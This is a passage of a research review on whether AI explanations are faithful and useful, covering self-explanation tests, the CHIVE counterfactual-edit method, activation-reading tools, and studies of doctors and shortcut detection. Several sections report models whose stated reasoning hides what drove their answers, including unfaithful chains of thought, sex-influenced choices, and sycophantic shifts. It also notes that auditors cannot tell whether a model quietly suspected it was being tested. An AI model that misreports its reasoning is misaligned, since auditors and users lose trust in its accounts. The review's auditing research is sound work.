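Chance doesn't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, because the reasoning models could identify the smallest of several edits almost perfectly. The researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer in 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The model referred to the decision as if another model had made it. Telling it to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

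Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favorable conclusion by asking a different question. They had 18 language models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a real record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

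$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in prediction accuracy from explanations, divided by the largest increase possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the increase is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to accuracy increases of 4 to 11 percentage points.

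The researchers took their edits from real records because artificial edits often test something other than the explanation. In an example they cite, a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea and gives both weights. An observer can't use this explanation to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills.

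The two results are compatible. An explanation that blood pressure raised the risk helps an observer guess the model's answer for a patient with lower blood pressure, even if the model can't identify the reading at which its answer would change. The 2026 study also sorted numbers into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so the observers rarely needed an exact threshold. Even the best score was just over a third of the possible improvement.

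Some of that shortfall arises because the models answer inconsistently, so no explanation could make them fully predictable. The researchers estimated that an observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would score 78% for one model and 91% for another. The actual scores were about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

An explanation can also help predict a model's behavior without reflecting any self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 models' explanations with ones from other model families that had given the same answers, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was even smaller for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a competent explanation of why a patient might have heart disease, regardless of which model wrote it.

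For an auditor, the failures matter more than the average. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the model's answer incorrectly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation would not suspect that sex had affected the answer. This wasn't the general pattern, though. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did.

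All the observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar before-and-after test with people as well. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too, although it covered only one domain.

### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Tables of patients and planted hints are tidy compared with what people ask chatbots. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it. It works in four steps:

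1. *Sample.* The system runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes/no question that decides whether a response shows the behavior. The question stays fixed from then on, and the behavior must occur in at least 30% of responses.
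3. *Investigate.* The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs. It does this about 10 to 15 times per case, to test rival hypotheses as well as its favorite.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the system discards weakly supported cases.

Karvonen and colleagues take their right answers from experiments rather than from the proposed explanations, even though those are often compelling. Each investigation yields up to four claims that a certain edit changes how often the behavior occurs. The researchers count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was at most 15 points, and they leave out anything in between. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without it, the standard error of the difference is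 at most 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the function returns values from 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, which changes nothing about what the code does, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. The rate fell by 83 points, so the claim that renaming matters is true. Other edits to the same prompt show how the thresholds work:

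| Edit | Error rate (originally 87%) | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Left out |
| Rename the parameters `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment saying what the parameters do | 73% | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | False |

Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of on the arithmetic. The false claims are hard to dismiss without running the experiment, because the investigator found each one plausible enough to test.

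CHIVE also finds unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

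### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A predictor, in most runs Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In one condition it had only the conversation. In the others it could also call one of the tools up to five times, for example to get descriptions of the activations at words of its choice. For Gemma, the final test set contained 1,294 claims. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

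| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. To try to reverse the result, the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of words per call, and had another model improve the instructions for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without a chain of thought, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims before quality filtering, but found no uplift in any of these tests.

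The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model for a chatbot, even though that model cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required replies in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that adding the requirement would not change the recommendation.

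In another case, Gemma needed the name of a channel on Twitch, a streaming site, and used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The predictor noticed this when it had only the conversation. When it also had the descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it concluded that Gemma had thought of one. Across all the claims, the natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

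A likely reason is that the tools describe what is present in the activations rather than what causes what. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims often mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). Vaguer clues turned up for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the predictor's estimate improved the AUC by only 0.001, so they contained almost no information beyond what a reader could get from the conversation.

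All three kinds of tool have helped auditors find habits that researchers had trained into a model, but such habits may be easier to see in activations than other habits. People also commonly defend the tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural-language autoencoders this way. Karvonen's group described each behavior to older Claude models without naming the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that the hypotheses were easy to reach without the tool, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier.

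The predictors could read the model's activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out edits to the prompt because they would run the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict, and edits to the activations because they would come close to doing so. The test therefore doesn't cover methods that work by intervening, like the "Texas" to "California" replacement in Claude Haiku 3.5. The highest achievable score is also unknown. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so an AUC of 0.81 might already be near the limit. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the tools also failed on a harder set of reasoning-model claims where the predictor had been unsure and scored 0.78.

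For the behaviors in this test, an auditor should edit the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues treat the result mainly as a warning about questions that no such edit can answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. Developers already use these tools on such questions and have no way to check the answers. The test doesn't show that the tools fail there, but if a tool can't help with questions of the same form when the answers are known, there is little reason to trust it when they aren't. The missing causal information may be in the weights instead of the activations, or in the activations in a form that current tools don't extract.

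### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can try to train models to explain themselves better. Hase and Potts rewarded chains of thought that let a second model predict the first one's answer to an altered question. When a chain of thought failed to do this, the model rewrote it to admit the cue's influence and was then trained on the rewrite. The goal was to make the model honest about the cue, not to make it resist the cue. After training, gpt-oss-120b still told the donut eater "no", but it first wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

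The researchers scored the monitor with the geometric mean of two rates: how often it recognized that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it recognized that a cue had not. Training raised this score by 35 points on MMLU questions with hints. On the questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influential cues the monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

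Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, but the accuracy of predictions rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, even this gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on hints didn't improve results on these variations, or vice versa. Training on hints that favored an answer barely helped even with hints that opposed one. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 on the first kind of hint and from 53 to 57 on the second. A developer who tested only the first kind would have badly overestimated how honest the model's reasoning had become.

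Karvonen and colleagues hoped that training on more varied data would generalize further. They showed a model its own conversation and a claim from CHIVE, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. The larger model had investigated itself, so it couldn't have been copying a stronger model's judgment. Both models improved considerably on new claims, including claims about a different kind of conversation. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

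They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not included. When asked whether a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict, the untrained Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with 9% false alarms. The larger model also got better at ranking cases by how likely the opinion was to have mattered, but it rarely answered yes. It identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with no false alarms.

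A yes/no answer helps only someone who already suspects a particular cause, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write out the causes of their behavior. On hints, this training raised the larger model's accuracy in naming the cue as the cause from 59% to 68% but didn't improve the smaller model's. On CHIVE claims, the untrained models' explanations didn't help any of five observer models. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers, but their specific, confident claims were often wrong and misled strong observers, which did better reading the conversation alone.

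These results are much less favorable than those of the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model that classifies patients can list the features that doctors usually consider and will often be right, but there is no comparable list of reasons why a model misreads `randomNum`.

The two studies also had different results on privileged access, information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer cannot. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both themselves and each other, using identical sets of 23,944 claims. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations, but their outside models had seen only one question and answer, whereas those in Karvonen's study had learned from thousands of experiments on the target model.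 If a trained outside model does just as well, a developer could have a separate model explain the one in use without changing it. The question remains open, because an earlier study of hints did find privileged access with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that in their more varied test, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and that an advantage might appear with more training data.

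## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

Often a model gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist sees a suggested diagnosis and either accepts it or chooses another. An explanation is informative here if it leads to better decisions, perhaps because it helps the radiologist notice that a particular suggestion is wrong. Predicting the model's outputs isn't enough, since a radiologist can correctly predict that the model will suggest a wrong diagnosis and still accept it.

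### The comparisons a study needs

A complete experiment measures accuracy on the same cases in four conditions: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's advice, and the person with the advice and an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the last two. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction by showing them at different stages of the same decision.

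The model-alone condition shows whether the person contributes anything. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, from synergy, where it does better than either partner alone. Synergy is also known as complementary performance:

$$\text{pair} > \max(\text{person}, \text{model}).$$

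A pair that falls short of this may still be worth having. The law may require a human decision, and a person may prevent rare, very harmful errors that barely affect average accuracy.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the model's wrong one, so the experimenter has to record each person's decision before showing the advice. If that decision already matched the model's, the experimenter can't tell whether the advice had any influence. Other studies count every acceptance of wrong advice, which is simpler but includes mistakes people would have made anyway.

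Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to both ways of counting because both judge a decision by its outcome. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a model that is right 99.999% of the time, and it would be odd to call that decision inappropriate when the model happens to be wrong. They recommend judging the person and model together by their overall performance. Acceptance rates are still useful for finding out why an explanation did or didn't improve that performance.

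### More agreement without more accuracy

Suppose a model advises on 100 yes/no decisions and is right about 80 of them, while people alone would be right about 75.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 80 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

The explanation raises people's agreement with the model by 8 points but doesn't change their accuracy, because they accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones. The person and model show complementary performance with or without the explanation, so a study that tested people only with the explanation might have credited it for this performance.

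If $p$ is the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of right advice that people accept and $b$ the share of wrong advice that they accept, then for yes/no decisions

$$\text{accuracy} = pa + (1-p)(1-b),$$

and an explanation that changes the two acceptance rates changes accuracy by $p\,\Delta a - (1-p)\,\Delta b$. In the example, this is $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 20 = 0$ points. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would raise accuracy by 2.5 points, even though people would be just as bad at spotting its errors. An explanation that only makes people more compliant can therefore look helpful if the experimenter pairs them with a very accurate model.

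### Clear models and apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online participants estimated the selling prices of apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which adds up an amount for each feature, and it used either two features or eight. Some participants saw these amounts (the clear model), while others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price (the opaque model). The clear and opaque versions made the same predictions, so any difference between them in people's decisions had to come from the presentation.

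In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs. They also expressed slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model. But they followed its advice no more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by copying it.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its price was far too high. People with a clear model corrected this error less than people with an opaque one. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people, where the New York prices were scaled down to typical American ones.

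In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear models disappeared. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment by warning half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the clear model again corrected the error less when they weren't warned, but the researchers found no significant difference among participants who were.

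The three-bathroom apartment was invented and had no true price, so this part of the experiment measured how far people's estimates were from the model's. But the first two experiments included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people with a clear model estimated its selling price less accurately.

The researchers themselves had used the clear model to anticipate the error, since the amount per bathroom showed them that its prediction would be wrong for an apartment with too many bathrooms. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had also looked at a general pattern in a model, whereas the participants here judged one apartment at a time.

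### When the person and the model are equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when earlier studies reported a benefit from explanations, the model alone had usually done better than the person and model together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, the model 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. When the model is that much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them accept more of its advice improves their decisions.

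Bansal and colleagues therefore selected test items on which the model was about as accurate as people. The model was right on 84% of beer and book reviews, which people had to judge as positive or negative, and on 65% of reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. On the reviews, workers earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the model.

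Every group that received the model's advice outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate. Those who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer reached 88%. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence didn't significantly improve people's performance in any of the three tasks.

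On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the numerical example. On book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the model's errors when they saw the explanation. Most of these errors were easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that participants may have learned from them to rely on the model less.

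They also tried to reduce over-reliance by adding an argument for the second-best answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases than when they saw an explanation for only the top answer, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Participants still liked this approach. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version written by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

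### What the pooled studies show

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People working with a model did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the person and the model working alone ($g = -0.23$, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made almost no difference to the second result, which was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without, with heavily overlapping intervals.

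Whether the person or the model was better alone mattered much more. Pairs did better than either the person or the model alone when the person was stronger ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the model alone when the model was stronger ($g = -0.54$). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. They advise the field to put less effort into studying explanations and more into dividing the work between people and models.

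Comparing experiments that happened to include explanations with others that didn't is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because the two groups may differ in other ways. This also applies to a newer result that appears more favorable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better partner alone ($g = -0.35$). This time, improvements over people alone were larger in experiments that included explanations ($p = 0.002$).

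The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct it for the number of features they examined. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The finding is also about augmentation, and an explanation can increase augmentation just by getting people to follow a model that performs better than they do. To rule that out, a study has to measure how the model performs alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that measured this.

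### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld think the results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and most explanations don't. Their main example is a model that judges whether a maze has a way through and draws the path it found. Finding a path can take a long time, but checking a drawn one is quick. The person can accept the model's answer when the path is valid and work only on the remaining mazes. An invalid path, however, doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

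Even an inaccurate model can improve people's decisions if its explanations let them verify its answers. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and a model only 10%, but the model's explanations always show whether its answer is right. The person can accept the right answers and classify the remaining images alone. If they are still 80% accurate on those, their overall accuracy is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$.

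Highlighted words in a film review don't allow such a check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the model calls a review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may show exactly what the model relied on without showing whether the review is positive. Highlighting works well, though, when the question is where Einstein was born and the model marks "born in Ulm" in a trusted source. An explanation's faithfulness matters less for such decisions than for an audit, because a valid path proves that the maze has a solution no matter how the model found that path.

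Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. In all five cases where it did, people who used the model with explanations did better than either people or the model alone. These cases involved trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. In the other 24 cases, Fok and Weld found no such improvement that they could attribute to the explanation. People using the model with explanations did better than either alone in three of those cases, but they also did so when they saw only the model's answer and confidence.

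This clean split is less convincing because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and "allows verification" is vague enough to fit almost any explanation that turned out to help. The successful studies also used different tasks from most of the others. A better test would keep the task the same and change only whether people can check the answer.

Fok and Weld propose such a test, in which a model predicts which of three maze exits is nearest. They expect that drawing only the path to that exit won't help people, who still can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits should help. If both kinds of drawing helped equally, that would be evidence against their theory.

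### Doctors with explained advice

Medicine is a harder case for the theory, because a doctor can often check part of an explanation but not the diagnosis. A radiologist can see whether a scan contains the shadow described in the explanation, but may still be unsure which disease caused it.

The results are mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI advice. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count does not account for how large each study was or how carefully it was done. The review also found cases in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, which is a desirable effect.

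Saliency maps, which show the pixels that influenced a model's prediction, did little to improve decisions in one of the better studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Fok and Weld would expect this, since knowing which pixels influenced a prediction doesn't tell a surgeon whether it is right.

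Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately, on average, when a model's predictions came with explanations designed to resemble their own. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared.) The average gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant ($p = 0.013$), but individual results varied widely. With explanations, 34 dermatologists performed better, 20 performed worse and 22 performed the same.

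The most detailed evidence on explanations from language models comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, and to write the diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no help, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

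- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, meaning a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought)

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than with no help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than with a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points higher than with a differential diagnosis (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the single diagnosis nor the differential diagnosis was significantly better than no help.

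The 7.2-point difference may not be due to the explanations alone, because the advice also changed. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained 5 points from the extra correct diagnosis without reading any of the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. A statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favored the step-by-step format over the single diagnosis ($p = 0.016$). When they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this second method discards the patients for whom the advice was most likely to make a difference.

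They conclude that explaining the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but the acceptance rates give little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the single-diagnosis format. These rates are based on only a handful of patients, and not the same ones in each group, so they can't rule out a benefit. If the step-by-step format did help, it may have been mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses.

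Doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on an answer too early, but GPT-4's lists had the opposite effect. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it 63.3% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong too. GPT-4's first choice was right for only 13 of the 20 patients in this format, so the format's weak result may partly reflect worse advice.

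A cleaner experiment would give every group identical diagnoses and vary only the explanations. It could also include placebo explanations, as in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In that study, clinicians chose an insulin dose first without help, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation of how much each feature had contributed to the recommendation. For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the contributions among the features.

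## Testing whether explanations reveal shortcuts that fail in new settings

A radiologist who checks a model's suggestions one at a time may never notice that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the scan. The suggestions are usually right while the scans come from the same hospitals, but they start to fail when the model is used at a hospital with different tags. An explanation helps with transfer if someone can use it to find such a shortcut before the model is used at the new hospital.

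### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

Suppose that one hospital mostly screens healthy people and another mostly treats breast cancer, and that their tissue images have different tints. A model trained on images from both can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the cancer. If the tint matches the diagnosis in a share $s$ of the images, a model that goes only by the tint has

$$\text{accuracy} = s.$$

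In the training data, $s$ might be 0.98. Developers normally take their test images from the same collection, so $s$ is 0.98 there too and the model passes. The asthma rule passed its tests for a similar reason. In a new setting where the tint has nothing to do with the diagnosis, $s$ falls to about 0.5 and the model does no better than chance. This difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is called a distribution shift.

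Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, selected real microscope images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from another. A network trained on 800 of these images classified 99.0% of 200 held-out images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers from every combination of hospital and diagnosis, it classified 55.3% correctly, and only 9.2% in the worst combination. The held-out set had only two images of each rare combination, so getting all four wrong would have lowered its accuracy by only two percentage points.

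Shortcuts also arise without researchers planting them. The same study includes images of ovarian follicles, which the network had to classify as dormant or growing. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion for the stage. The network classified 84.5% of the test images correctly overall, but only 48.1% in the worst combination of size and stage.

### Wolves, horses and quality testers

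Two early examples suggested that explanations could expose shortcuts. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognized wolves by the snow in the background. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that another classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Researchers call such models Clever Hans classifiers, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

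Striking examples show that a heat map can highlight a shortcut, but not how often reviewers will recognize a shortcut they haven't been told about, or how often the same reviewers will suspect a sound model.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, studied both heat maps and the people reading them. They first trained a network on photographs in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared heat maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

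They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, produced the same medians. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

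Most testers said that the shortcut model's heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, which got medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Testers cannot spot a shortcut this way, because the model's predictions on ordinary test images are right.

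### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) noticed that explanations had often succeeded when somebody already knew or suspected the shortcut, and asked what happens when nobody does. In their example, an engineer receives a finished model that detects knee arthritis, without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

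They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The model had to sort the hand X-rays by stage of bone growth. To create a shortcut, they added a signal to the training images of one class only. For example, they pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. The other two signals were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, which is much harder to notice.

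The researchers also checked whether each model had learned the shortcut. Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $\tilde{x}$ the same image with the signal added, $f$ the model's predicted class and $j$ the class that had the signal in training. The spurious score is

$$P\big(f(\tilde{x}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big),$$

the share of images that switch to class $j$ when the signal is added. If pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays of older children makes the model call 90 of them pre-pubertal, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as relying on a signal if it scored above 0.85. They counted it as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

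They then measured how similar certain heat maps were. Write $E_{\text{short}}$ for the shortcut model's heat map, $E_{\text{sound}}$ for the sound model's, $g$ for an ideal map that marks only the signal, and $S$ for visual similarity. The three measures are

$$\text{K-SSD} = S\big(E_{\text{short}}(\tilde{x}),\, g\big),$$
$$\text{CCM} = S\big(E_{\text{short}}(x),\, E_{\text{sound}}(x)\big),$$
$$\text{FAM} = S\big(E_{\text{sound}}(\tilde{x}),\, E_{\text{short}}(\tilde{x})\big).$$

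K-SSD, the known spurious signal detection measure, should be high, because the shortcut model's map should mark the tag when the tag is present. CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, covers the case where an engineer doesn't know about the tag and looks at images without it. If CCM is high, the shortcut model's maps look like a sound model's, and nothing seems wrong to the engineer. FAM, the false alarm measure, is high when the two models' maps look alike on tagged images. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the sound model's map directly with the ideal map $g$ and should be low, because a sound model doesn't use the tag.

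The researchers treat similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the tag, in the order hands / knees / dogs:

| Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 |
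| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

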